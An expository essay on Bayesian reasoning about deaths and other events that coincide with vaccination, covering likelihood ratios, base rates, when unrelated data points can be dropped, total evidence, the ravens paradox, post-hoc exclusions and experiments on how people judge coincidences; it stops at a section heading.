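# Bayesian reasoning about coincidental events, and when an unrelated data point can be dropped

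## Base rates, likelihood ratios and a lightning strike

People die every day, so after any large vaccination campaign some of the vaccinated will die within a week of the injection. The vaccine may have caused a few of these deaths. The rest are coincident events, which follow vaccination but are not caused by it. Bayesian reasoning, a part of probability theory, gives a rule for how much one such death should change an opinion about the vaccine, which can range from not at all to a great deal.

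A case from the "not at all" end is a 72-year-old man in a trial of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine who was struck by lightning on 28 July 2020. He spent two days in hospital with an arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat, and recovered. *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*, which the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that December for its outside advisers, lists him among three vaccinated participants with serious adverse events and puts the strike 28 days after his vaccination. (Zhang and Goswami (2022), in the agency's later review, *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum*, counted 29 days from his second dose, a difference that doesn't matter here.) The trial had 600 adults in three equal groups, who received a lower dose, a higher dose or saline. It was separate from the 30,000-person trial that measured how well the vaccine worked.

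A lightning strike can be filed under vaccine safety because the Pan American Health Organization defines an adverse event following immunization as any untoward medical occurrence after vaccination, whether or not the vaccine played a part. Investigators record the event first and judge its cause afterwards. If they judged the cause first, the record would hold only events that somebody already suspected the vaccine of causing, and nobody could use it to find unsuspected harms.

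This case was easy to judge, and the FDA's reviewers agreed with the trial's investigators that the event was unrelated to the vaccine. Still, the records show how easily a coincidental event can lose the detail that shows it was a coincidence. Moderna's *Clinical Study Report mRNA-1273-P201 Addendum 1* (2023) has two entries for the man: "Struck by lightning", under injuries, and "Arrhythmia", under cardiac disorders, the latter at the highest severity grade on the form. Someone who extracted only the cardiac entries would find a 72-year-old with a dangerous heart rhythm a month after vaccination, and no mention of the lightning.

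The raw count can mislead too. Zhang and Goswami found that during the blinded phase of the trial, seven vaccinated participants, including the man struck by lightning, had a serious adverse event, and nobody on saline did. But two thirds of the participants had received the vaccine, so even if it had no effect, all seven cases would be in the vaccine group about 6% of the time.

### Two questions about one event

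We can ask whether the vaccine caused his arrhythmia, and whether the vaccine causes arrhythmias in general. Teaching slides from ADVAC (2014), a vaccinology course, define "cause" differently for the two questions. For an individual, it means the vaccine was a factor in the patient's developing the condition, and for a population, it means the vaccine raises the risk of the condition. For deaths, the individual question is whether the vaccine caused this particular death, and the general question is whether it ever causes this kind of death, and how often.

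Answering either question can leave the other open. In the lightning case, the answer to the individual question is clearly no, but this has no bearing on the general question, since a vaccine that did cause arrhythmias would not protect anyone from thunderstorms. Conversely, by January 2022 safety monitoring had established that Moderna's vaccine raises the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, most of all in men under 40. The answer to the general question is therefore yes for myocarditis, but this does not settle why any one vaccinated man has it, because COVID-19 can also cause it. A structured judgement about one person's case is usually called a causality assessment, and the World Health Organization has a manual for it, *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019).

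People who argue about a death after vaccination often move from the individual question to the general one without noticing. "It obviously wasn't the vaccine" answers the individual question, while "so it tells us nothing about the vaccine" is a claim about the general one. The second claim often follows from the first, but only when the first is based on something like a lightning strike. It does not follow when the first is based on the dead person's age, as the numbers below show.

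### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The odds form of Bayes' theorem is the easiest to use by hand. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* introduces it with an invented disease. Out of 100 patients, 20 are sick, and a test comes up positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. So 18 sick patients and 24 healthy ones test positive, and a patient with a positive test has an 18 in 42 chance of being sick, or about 43%.

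Using odds gives the same answer faster. Before the test there is 1 sick patient for every 4 healthy ones. A sick patient is 3 times as likely as a healthy one to test positive (90% versus 30%). Multiplying 1 to 4 by 3 to 1 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is again 43%. The calculation uses only the ratio of the two rates, so a test that came up positive for 45% of the sick and 15% of the healthy would give the same answer.

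In general, take two rival hypotheses, H₁ and H₀, and a piece of evidence E. Write P(H₁) for the probability of H₁ before anyone has seen the evidence, P(H₁ | E) for its probability given the evidence, and P(E | H₁) for the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true. Then:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₀ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₀) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₀)

The left side is the posterior odds, which measure how strongly the evidence, together with everything known before it, favours H₁ over H₀. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the same comparison before the evidence came in. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under H₁ divided by its probability under H₀. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

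The proof starts from the definition P(E | H₁) = P(E and H₁) / P(H₁). Multiplying both sides by P(H₁) gives P(E and H₁), and the same holds for H₀, so the right-hand side of the formula equals P(E and H₁) / P(E and H₀). Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by P(E) gives P(H₁ | E) / P(H₀ | E), which is the left-hand side.

Evidence bears on a hypothesis only by comparison with another one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A death supports the hypothesis that the vaccine kills only if it fits that hypothesis better than it fits the hypothesis that the vaccine is harmless.

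### What one death is worth

How well a death fits the harmless hypothesis depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in a given group and period without the suspected cause. In the placebo half of the large Moderna trial, Zhang and Goswami counted 16 deaths among 15,162 people over roughly five months, or about 5 deaths per 100,000 people per week. Another 16 people died in the vaccine half. Early in the trial, when 13 people had died, the causes included heart attacks, a suicide and a head injury, and the FDA wrote that such events occur at such rates in the general population at these ages.

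Now suppose, purely for the sake of the example, that a vaccine kills 1 recipient in 100,000 within a week, in addition to everything else that people die of. Call this H₁. Under H₀ the vaccine never kills anyone. The evidence is that a particular recipient died, from whatever cause, during the week after the injection. If b is that person's base rate for the week and v is the extra risk under H₁, the likelihood ratio is

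(b + v) / b = 1 + v / b

Only the size of the extra risk relative to the base rate matters. A frail person with a 5% yearly risk of dying has an average weekly base rate of about 96 in 100,000, which the vaccine would raise to about 97. A healthy person with a yearly risk of 0.1% has a weekly base rate of about 1.9 in 100,000, which the same vaccine would raise to 2.9.

| Evidence: a death in the week after vaccination | Probability if the vaccine never kills | Probability if it kills 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio |
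|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, yearly risk of death 5% | 96.2 in 100,000 | 97.2 in 100,000 | 1.01 |
| Any cause, yearly risk of death 0.1% | 1.9 in 100,000 | 2.9 in 100,000 | 1.5 |
| Lightning, either person | The same under both | The same under both | 1 |

Someone who starts with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 that the vaccine kills at this rate should move to about 1.01 to 1,000 on hearing of the frail person's death, and to about 1.5 to 1,000 on hearing of the healthy person's. Neither death is anywhere near proof, but the healthy person's is much stronger evidence. "Old people die all the time" is a sound argument for giving the frail person's death very little weight, though not zero, since its likelihood ratio is about 1.01. For the average participant in Moderna's large trial, with a base rate of about 5 deaths in 100,000 a week, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2.

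The example assumes that the vaccine adds the same 1 in 100,000 to everyone's risk, which could be wrong. A vaccine might instead raise risk in proportion to frailty, say by making every recipient 50% more likely to die that week. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5 for both the frail person and the healthy one, and each death among the old would be as informative as each death among the young. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how the supposed harm works, which we can't learn from probability theory.

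The ratio also depends on the length of the risk window, the days after exposure in which an effect is thought possible. If the same extra death per 100,000 could fall anywhere in four weeks instead of one, the base rate for the window would be four times as high, and the healthy person's ratio would drop from 1.5 to 1.13.

### Why the lightning counts for nothing

A death by lightning gets a likelihood ratio of 1 for both people because it is equally probable under either hypothesis. Suppose the chance of such a death in a given week is 1 in a billion under H₀. It is also 1 in a billion under H₁, because a vaccine that kills through the body's reaction to it does not change the chance of being struck by lightning. The ratio would still be 1 if both chances were 1 in 10, so it does not depend on how rare the death is. Rarity makes a coincidence striking, but an event that is equally improbable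 under every hypothesis leaves the odds unchanged. Statisticians can treat it as an irrelevant data point, although they can delete it only under some further conditions.

The likelihood ratio can depend heavily on how an analyst describes the evidence. "Died of lightning" has a ratio of 1, whereas "died within a week, cause unrecorded" has a ratio of 1.01 or 1.5, even if lightning killed the person. Moderna's two entries for one man are a mild version of the problem.

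A better description of a death can also raise the likelihood ratio. Suppose the imaginary vaccine kills only by one rare kind of clot, which otherwise kills 1 person in 10 million per week. A death from that clot then has a likelihood ratio of about 101, whether the person was frail or healthy. If the frail person's death were recorded only as "any cause", it would have a ratio of only 1.01. Knowing the cause can therefore turn very weak evidence into strong evidence, provided the cause is right. Age alone is a poor reason to dismiss a death, because the ratio depends on the base rate of that kind of death at that age.

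All of this concerns the general question. The odds that the vaccine caused one particular death are a separate calculation, which requires some answer to the general question first.

If a death after vaccination raises the odds of H₁, survival must lower them, but survival is easy to forget because nobody reports it. Arbital gives a historical example of someone getting this backwards. In February 1942 Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was the most ominous sign of a plot. An absence of sabotage was more likely if there was no plot, so it was evidence against one. Each vaccine recipient who survives the week has a likelihood ratio of about 0.99999. Together, 100,000 survivors multiply the odds by about 0.37, which more than cancels two deaths among people with a 0.1% yearly risk of dying, each with a ratio of about 1.5. A person who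 hears about the deaths but not the survivors will end up with the wrong odds even if every ratio is correct.

### Where the deaths and the base rates come from

Investigators get data on deaths and base rates from several sources. VAERS, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, is a database that accepts reports from anyone of events after vaccination. The FDA's 2020 plan required those who gave Moderna's vaccine to report every serious event afterward, whether or not they thought the vaccine caused it. A cohort study compares what happens over time to vaccinated people and similar unvaccinated people. Moderna planned one among members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health-care provider. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to receive the vaccine or a placebo, and the placebo group supplies the base rate.

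Random allocation does not make a trial large enough to detect rare effects. Zhang and Goswami reported no anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction, within 30 minutes of an injection in the large trial, where 15,184 people received the vaccine, most of them twice. In wider use there were about 10 cases per million doses, or 1 in 100,000, the same frequency as the imaginary fatal effect above. The expected number of cases in the trial was therefore about 0.3, and a trial of that size would have none roughly three times out of four. Monitoring after authorisation found the reaction. The low base rate helped, because hardly anyone goes into anaphylaxis by chance in the half hour after an injection, so even a single well-documented report has a high likelihood ratio.

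## When a data point can be dropped without loss

The lightning strike had a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the prior odds by 1 does not change them. Schurz (2025) states in *The requirement of total evidence* that a hypothesis has the same probability given both the relevant and irrelevant evidence as given the relevant evidence alone, so we can omit the irrelevant evidence. Establishing that the ratio is 1 is hard because an analyst almost never has just one piece of evidence.

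If E and L are two pieces of evidence, the likelihood ratio for both together is

P(E and L | H₁) / P(E and L | H₀) = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₀) × P(L | E, H₁) / P(L | E, H₀)

The last fraction compares the probabilities of L for someone who already knows E. L can be dropped only if that fraction is 1, and a fact with a ratio of 1 by itself can have a very different ratio once other facts are known. Suppose that in a randomised trial a coin toss assigns participant 412 to the vaccine. The coin lands the same way whether or not the vaccine kills, so the allocation has a ratio of 1. Participant 412 then dies of the rare clot from the earlier example. Without the allocation, this death has a ratio of about 51. Learning that participant 412 had the vaccine raises the ratio to the earlier figure of 101, and learning that they had saline lowers it to 1. The allocation therefore can't be dropped once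 the death is part of the evidence.

### Two kinds of death

The usual case for dropping unrelated deaths involves counts. Counts of rare, independent events generally follow a Poisson distribution: if the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. Let s₀ and s₁ be the expected numbers of deaths of the suspected kind without and with a vaccine effect, and u₀ and u₁ the expected numbers of unrelated deaths. The analyst observes x suspected deaths and y unrelated ones. If the two counts are independent, we can multiply their probabilities, and the factorials cancel:

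likelihood ratio = [e^(s₀ − s₁) × (s₁/s₀)^x] × [e^(u₀ − u₁) × (u₁/u₀)^y]

If the vaccine does not affect the unrelated deaths, u₁ equals u₀ and the second bracket is e^0 × 1^y, which is 1 for every value of y. The analyst therefore does not need to know how many unrelated deaths there were.

For example, suppose the expected number of suspected deaths is 2 without an effect and 6 with one, and the expected number of unrelated deaths is 100 either way. The analyst observes 6 suspected deaths and 100 unrelated ones.

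| What the analyst knows | Probability without an effect | Probability with an effect | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 suspected deaths | 0.0120 | 0.1606 | 13 |
| 100 unrelated deaths | 0.0399 | 0.0399 | 1 |
| Both counts | 0.00048 | 0.00640 | 13 |
| Only the total, 106 deaths | 0.0358 | 0.0387 | 1.08 |

Someone with prior odds of 1 to 100 would move to about 13 to 100 on the two separate counts, but would hardly move on the total. The unrelated deaths vary by about 10 from one such group to the next by chance, which is enough to hide a difference of 4. The analyst can therefore ignore the 100 unrelated deaths without losing any information about the effect, but would lose almost all of it by adding them to the other 6. Different splits of the same total would support very different conclusions. With 2 suspected deaths and 104 unrelated ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16,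 or about 6 to 1 against an effect, and with 10 and 96 it would be over 1,000.

### What has to hold before a death can go

The unrelated deaths cancelled because their rate was the same under both hypotheses. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, H₂, that the vaccine weakens everybody a little and raises the expected number of "unrelated" deaths from 100 to 110. Then observing 100 such deaths gives a likelihood ratio of 0.63 for H₂ against H₀, and observing 120 gives a ratio of 4.2. An analyst who had deleted these deaths could not tell the two cases apart. A death is irrelevant only relative to a particular set of hypotheses, and adding a hypothesis can make it relevant again. For example, a fatal fall from a ladder is irrelevant if the only suspected side effect is clotting, but it could be relevant if the vaccine might also cause fainting.

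The rule for deleting a death also matters, because deletion turns the death into missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian analyst may ignore the process that removed the data. First, the data must be "missing at random". By Rubin's definition, quoted in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013), this means that, given the data we can see, the pattern of gaps is equally probable whatever the missing values were. Second, the parameter that governs the gaps must be distinct from the one under study, so that learning how the gaps arose would teach us nothing about the vaccine.

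The first of these can fail for blank death certificates. Suppose doctors leave the cause blank on 1% of ordinary certificates, but on half of those for the suspected clot, because they fear a lawsuit. With the numbers above, the expected number of blanks is 2 without an effect and 4 with one. Four blank certificates then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 in favor of an effect, so an analyst who drops them as uninformative loses evidence.

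Rubin's conditions also cover only gaps that the analyst can see. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin over each of the 6 suspected deaths, deletes 3 and tells nobody. The clerk's rule depends on neither exposure nor result. An analyst who knew about the deletions would halve the expected number of deaths, from 2 to 1 without an effect and from 6 to 3 with one, and get a ratio of 3.7 in favour of an effect. An analyst who did not know would compare the 3 remaining deaths with the original 2 and 6 and get 0.49, which is evidence against an effect. A rule that depends on exposure is worse, since a reviewer who strikes out deaths more readily among the vaccinated can make a harmful vaccine look safe with fairly few deletions. This is why trials try to keep the people who judge causes of death from knowing which treatment each participant received.

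In the Poisson example the analyst also knew the base rates. Without them, the unrelated deaths are needed. Suppose nobody knows how many people had the vaccine, only that there are normally 2 deaths of the suspected kind for every 100 others without an effect, and 6 with one. Six suspected deaths alone can't show whether there is an effect, because they could come from a small group with an effect or a large group without one. The 100 unrelated deaths indicate the size of the group. Comparing 6 suspected deaths out of 106 with the expected shares gives a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favor of an effect, close to the 13 found when the base rates were known. With 300 unrelated deaths, the same 6 would give a ratio of about 0.006, or nearly 180 to 1 against an effect. Researchers who take their base rate from the same data they are testing are often in this position.

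### The days before the death

Even when the death itself can go, the person's time at risk has to stay. Suppose someone runs a constant daily risk h of the suspected death and g of an unrelated one. The probability of surviving both for t days is e^(−(h+g)t), and the probability density of an unrelated death at time t is g × e^(−(h+g)t). If two hypotheses differ about h but agree about g, everything with g in it cancels, and the likelihood ratio is

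e^(−(h₁ − h₀)t)

The lightning drops out of the ratio, but the t days before it still count. The person could have had a clot during those days and didn't, which is slight evidence against the vaccine causing clots. For one person, the correction is very small. In the earlier example, with an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 over a week, the ratio for someone killed by lightning halfway through the week is 0.999995, so the "1" in the lightning row of the earlier table was rounded.

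The correction is larger where many people die. If 30% of 10,000 nursing-home residents die of unrelated causes at a steady rate over a year, the group lives about 8,400 person-years. If the analyst removes the 3,000 dead along with the time they lived, only 7,000 person-years remain, and the rate of suspected deaths is 20% too high. Doing this only to the vaccinated would make a harmless vaccine look 20% more dangerous than no vaccine. The opposite mistake, counting the dead as if they had been at risk all year, makes the rate 16% too low.

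So the clock runs until the death and then stops. What comes afterwards is not an ordinary gap in the data. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) has the example of an AIDS trial that tracks immune-cell counts. If a patient moves away, we can sensibly ask what the later counts would have been, but it is less clear that we can ask this about a patient who has died. (Self-controlled studies, which compare different periods in the same person's life, can leave out people who had no event, for reasons special to that design.)

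### Total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed the requirement of total evidence in *On the application of inductive logic* (1947). Under this rule, anyone assigning a probability should use all the evidence available. Dropping a lightning strike doesn't break the rule if the probability is the same with or without it. But Carnap doubted that such cases are common, and Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, in *The principle of total evidence reprised*, quote his remark from 1950 that "cases of strict irrelevancy are much more rare than is usually assumed".

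In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should use all the evidence we have. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts his example of a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding, and another given that fact plus everything else we know about the race. On the view Ayer was attacking, both are correct, each relative to its own evidence. Anyone placing a bet would still want to use the second, and Ayer asked what justified this.

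The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Schurz illustrates the proof with an umbrella. The chance of rain tomorrow is 20%. Taking an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. Without more information, taking it has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so we leave it at home. Now suppose we can look at a barometer first. If it has fallen, the chance of rain is 95%, and if it hasn't, the chance is 15%. After a fall, taking the umbrella is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8, so we take it. If the barometer hasn't fallen, we still leave the umbrella at home. For these figures to fit an overall chance of 20%, the barometer must fall on 1 day in 16, so looking at it first is worth 2.8 / 16 = 0.175 on average.

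The general proof has the same structure. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility through result k of the observation, that is, its utility under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability that this hypothesis is true and result k occurs. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

An agent who sees the result before acting can pick the best act for it, while an agent who doesn't must pick one act for all results. The informed agent could always ignore the result and make the uninformed choice, so they cannot do worse in expectation. The two agents do equally well in expectation when one act is best whatever the result. An irrelevant data point changes no probabilities, so it changes no choices, and its value in Good's sense is exactly zero. Good's proof is about gathering new evidence, but he extended it to evidence we already have, the subject of Carnap's rule, by treating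 a look through one's own records as an observation.

The theorem is about expectation, so evidence can still mislead on a given occasion, as when the barometer falls before a dry day. It also assumes that looking at the evidence takes no time, money or effort. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, objected to Carnap that people forecast the weather without listing their evidence, and that statisticians knowingly leave out some of the data because using all of it is too unwieldy. That is a fair description of practice, but Good can count the extra effort against using all the data. Other objections are more serious. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false when taken without restrictions. *Can free evidence be bad?* proves that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, such as those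 who would give a range of probabilities for a vaccine's harm but refuse to name one number. I think most people are like that about most vaccines, so the theorem is a weaker guide here than it looks.

A murder case in Venice shows what can happen when a court ignores relevant evidence it already has. The victim's necklace was missing, and police found a broken one in the defendant's home. One laboratory got no DNA profile from it, but a second later found a small amount of DNA that matched the victim, though nobody could rule out contamination. The other findings were a fingermark in the victim's blood that matched neither the victim nor the defendant, shoe marks that did not match the defendant's shoes, and no trace of the victim's blood on the defendant's belongings. According to Taroni and colleagues, the court considered only the DNA match, and the defendant got a life sentence. None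 of the other findings has a likelihood ratio of 1, so leaving them out discarded relevant information.

### White shoes and black ravens

Ramsey (1990) proved Good's theorem before Good did, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that remained unpublished for some sixty years after his death. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. In 1940 she also published the first discussion of a puzzle of Carl Hempel's that bears on whether anything is ever strictly irrelevant.

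"All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A black raven seems to support the first sentence. A white shoe, which is neither black nor a raven, should then support the second, and so the first as well. But it seems absurd that we could learn about the colour of ravens by looking at shoes.

The standard Bayesian answer accepts that a white shoe supports "all ravens are black" but holds that the support is tiny. Suppose we draw objects at random from the whole world, and that if not all ravens are black, then half of them are. A black raven then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of "all ravens are black". If there is one non-black raven for every billion other non-black things, a white shoe has a ratio of 1.000000001. We mistake this for 1, which is harmless in practice.

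Vranas (2003) pointed out in *Hempel's Raven Paradox* that the weight is tiny only if learning that all ravens are black would leave our estimate of the share of black things in the world practically unchanged, and that hardly anyone had defended this assumption. Quiggin (2025) gives two simple examples in *Ravens, Shoes and the Structure of Confirmation*. In a world with one raven and one shoe whose colours are independent, the shoe's colour is no evidence about the raven's, so its weight is exactly zero. But if we draw two cards from an ordinary pack and the first is red, the probability that the second is black rises from 1/2 to 26/51, because one fewer red card remains. So whether the weight is zero or merely small depends on how our model connects the two things.

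This is also true of deaths, except that we usually know more about how people die than we do about the shoes in the puzzle.

Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, adds that negligible weights can add up. In the example above, someone who samples at random will see about half a billion non-black non-ravens for every black raven. Together, those non-ravens have a likelihood ratio of about 1.65, compared with 2 for the raven. Karmon concludes from this that the standard answer fails and that a white shoe must count for exactly nothing, for reasons that probability alone can't supply. One can accept the arithmetic, which matters a good deal for vaccines, without accepting that conclusion.

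Data points with ratios close to 1 can't safely be dropped when there are many of them. The death of each frail recipient in the earlier table had a ratio of 1.01. Suppose 312,000 such people have the vaccine and 300 die within a week, which is exactly the base rate. Together, the 300 deaths multiply the odds by about 22 in favour of the hypothesis that the vaccine kills 1 in 100,000, and the survivors multiply them by about 0.044. The product is about 0.98, so the data barely favour either side, as they should. An analyst who rounds each death's ratio to 1 and drops the deaths, but keeps the survivors, gets odds of about 23 to 1 against the hypothesis. The hypothesis might still be false, but this evidence against it comes only from the rounding.

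### Exclusions chosen after seeing the data

In the examples so far, the analyst decided which deaths were unrelated before looking at the counts. Now suppose an analyst sorts deaths into 20 causes, with 2 expected from each if the vaccine has no effect, and finds 2 deaths from most causes but 6 from pancreatitis. The analyst then names pancreatitis as the suspected kind of death and drops the other 19 as unrelated. If an effect would raise the expected number of pancreatitis deaths to 6, the likelihood ratio is 13, as before.

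Something has gone wrong, and the error-statistical school, whose best-known advocate is the philosopher Deborah Mayo, has a clear account of what. If the vaccine is harmless, the chance of 6 or more deaths from one cause fixed in advance is 1.7%. The chance that at least one of 20 causes gets there is 28%. The analyst's method would raise a false alarm more than a quarter of the time, and the ratio of 13 shows no sign of it. Mayo (2025) traces the dispute to the likelihood principle, on which, given the statistical model, all the evidence in the data is in the likelihoods. How often a method would mislead over many uses then has no bearing on what one result is worth. According to *Statistical “reforms” without philosophy are blind* (2015), a post on the Error Statistics blog, it is an asset of P-values that cherry-picking and multiple testing change them, while likelihood ratios stay the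 same. (A P-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect.)

Bayesians can reply that the ratio of 13 is correct for comparing "the vaccine causes pancreatitis" with "the vaccine does nothing", but an analyst who would have reported a high count for any of the 20 causes was considering 20 such hypotheses. If they were equally plausible beforehand, the ratio for "the vaccine causes one of these, and we don't know which" is the average of the 20 separate ratios. The ratio is 13 for pancreatitis and 0.16 for each cause with 2 deaths. If all 19 others had 2 deaths, the average is 0.82, which is slight evidence against an effect. The other 19 counts were relevant because each has a different expected value under one of the hypotheses, so the analyst should not have dropped them.

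*A Chess Scandal Revisited*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, applies the same reasoning to a run of 46 chess games selected for scrutiny. The post, partly written by ChatGPT with the blogger's approval, recommends either using all the games or modeling how the 46 were selected.

I find this reply convincing for exclusions, but the Bayesian has to be honest about how many hypotheses were considered, and a motivated analyst will not be. An error statistician needs the same honesty to correct a P-value for 20 comparisons, so neither school has an advantage on this point.

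Bayesians and error statisticians still disagree about whether the rule for stopping an experiment matters. The LessWrong post *Eliezer’s example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!* considers a coin that lands heads five times and then tails. The P-value is 0.22 if the experimenter planned six tosses, but 0.03 if the plan was to toss until the first tail. Under both plans, the probability of the sequence is f⁵(1 − f) for a coin that lands heads with frequency f, so the likelihood ratio between any two values of f is also the same. A Bayesian can therefore drop the plan as an irrelevant data point, while an error statistician keeps it because it is part of the method being evaluated.

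Seaman and colleagues describe a similar dispute between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, about a data set with no missing values. Heitjan held that the data were missing at random because nothing was missing. Diggle disagreed because a value's chance of going missing depended on the value itself, even though none had gone missing. Heitjan's definition covered only the pattern of missing values that occurred, while Diggle's covered every pattern that could have occurred.

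Neither school can correct for exclusions that nobody reports. One commenter under the coin post imagines tossing ten coins and showing only the heads. Bayesian reasoning can't help a reader who believes those were all the tosses. The pancreatitis calculation needed the counts for the other 19 causes. If the analyst had deleted them and published only the 6 deaths, a careful Bayesian reader would have arrived at 13.

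## Experiments on how people judge coincidences

The careful reader in the pancreatitis example was misled because the analyst had deleted the other 19 causes. People who hear about a coincidence are usually in the same position, because they learn what happened but not how many other possible events would have seemed just as remarkable.

In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller stated the point as a law, quoted in Gwern's *Origin of 'Littlewood's Law of Miracles'*: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." In a population of 250 million, something that happens to one person in a million each day happens 250 times a day, and nearly 100,000 times a year.

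If n people each have an independent chance p of some event, the chance that it happens to at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. For example, the rare clot kills 1 person in 10 million per week without any vaccine, so if 10 million people have a harmless vaccine, the chance that at least one of them dies of the clot within a week is 63%. With 30 million people it is 95%.

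The likelihood ratio of 101 in the earlier example was for a death from this clot in one particular recipient, chosen without knowing who would die. Someone who learns only that at least one of the 10 million recipients died of the clot has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, because at least one such death was likely even without a vaccine effect. Someone who learns that exactly one of them did has overwhelming evidence against the imaginary vaccine effect, which would have produced about 101 such deaths. Readers of a news story about one death usually learn only that at least one recipient died, but many react as if the story were about a recipient chosen in advance.

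*Coincidences* (Singal, 2004) repeats Diaconis and Mosteller's example of a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. The press put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is roughly the chance that a particular person who buys one ticket in each of two draws wins both. But the chance that someone in the United States would win twice within seven years was better than even.

People are bad at counting opportunities for a coincidence, even in simple cases. A room needs only 23 people for an even chance that two share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs. The number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible dates, so a year four times as long would need only about twice as many people. *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) describes a 1995 experiment by Matthews and Blackmore in which people expected the number needed to grow in direct proportion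 to the number of dates.

The p in the formula also differs between people. In a lecture on coincidences, Hart (2024) contrasts a librarian in Alaska with a park ranger in Virginia, who is much more likely to be struck by lightning. Roy Sullivan, who was struck seven times, was a park ranger in Virginia. His record is still astonishing, but calculating its probability from the national average gives a figure that is far too small.

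### Evidence for something we don't believe

Rarity alone doesn't explain why some events strike us as coincidences. On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks, New York's three-digit lottery came up 9-1-1. The chance of that was 1 in 1,000, the same as for 7-2-3, which would not have seemed like a coincidence.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, argue that 9-1-1 seems more of a coincidence than 7-2-3 because it would be much more probable if something were steering the draw, whereas 7-2-3 would not. They define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the theory we currently favour, but not necessarily by enough to make us accept the alternative, given its low prior probability. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratio is high, but the prior odds can be low enough to keep the posterior odds low.

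A coincidence in this sense is narrower than a coincident event. The lightning strike in the Moderna trial was a coincident event, but it isn't a coincidence here because its likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't support any alternative. A death from the rare clot can be one. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the vaccine causes the clot would move to about 1 to 10, which is a good reason to look for more cases but not yet to believe in the effect.

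Griffiths tested the idea in his dissertation, with two stories about the same numbers. In one, a coin lands heads eight times in a row in front of somebody who claims to move objects by thought. In the other, eight rats in a row are born male after their mothers receive a drug meant to affect the sex of the offspring. He compared "no effect", a 50% chance each time, with "some effect", under which every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand. For k heads in N tosses the likelihood ratio is

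2ᴺ / [(N + 1) × C(N, k)]

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. Eight heads out of eight give 256/9, or about 28, and so do eight male rats. Most of us would still believe in the drug sooner than in the psychic.

The participants were 101 Stanford undergraduates. Each saw eight results, each from 100 trials, with between 47 and 99 heads or male rats. Some rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was that a psychic had affected the coin tosses or a drug had affected the rats' sex. Others marked each result as "just a coincidence" or "compelling evidence".

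People required much stronger results from the psychics than from the drugs. They responded to 87 heads about as they did to 63 male rats. The share of people who called a result a coincidence fell as the rated probability of an effect rose (the correlation was −0.98), although different students gave the two kinds of answer. Griffiths then estimated the prior probability that best explained each student's answers. Among those who chose between coincidence and evidence, the median was 0.0004 for psychic powers and 0.23 for the drug. Among those who gave ratings, the medians were 0.0011 and 0.20. The table applies the first pair of medians to four of the results.

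| Heads or males in 100 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of psychic powers | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.13 | 0.005% | 4% |
| 63 | 3.7 | 0.15% | 52% |
| 70 | 430 | 15% | 99% |
| 87 | 1.8 trillion | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The agreement between the two pairs of medians is good evidence that students combined the numbers with a prior belief, and did so consistently. The model's close fit to the answers is weaker evidence, because Griffiths fitted a separate prior to each student.

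The last row doesn't fit the model. Someone with the median prior should be practically certain of psychic powers after 87 heads, but the students as a group were about as doubtful as they were about a drug that produced 63 males. Griffiths notes that their more extreme judgements were more cautious than his model's. To reach even odds after a ratio of 1.8 trillion, a student would need a prior of about one in two trillion, and it's hard to believe anyone's prior is that precise. A simpler explanation is that they also considered a third hypothesis, that somebody was cheating. 87 heads are about as likely under cheating as under psychic powers, and cheating is far more plausible to begin with, so the students may have been right to be cautious.

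### Birthdays and bombs

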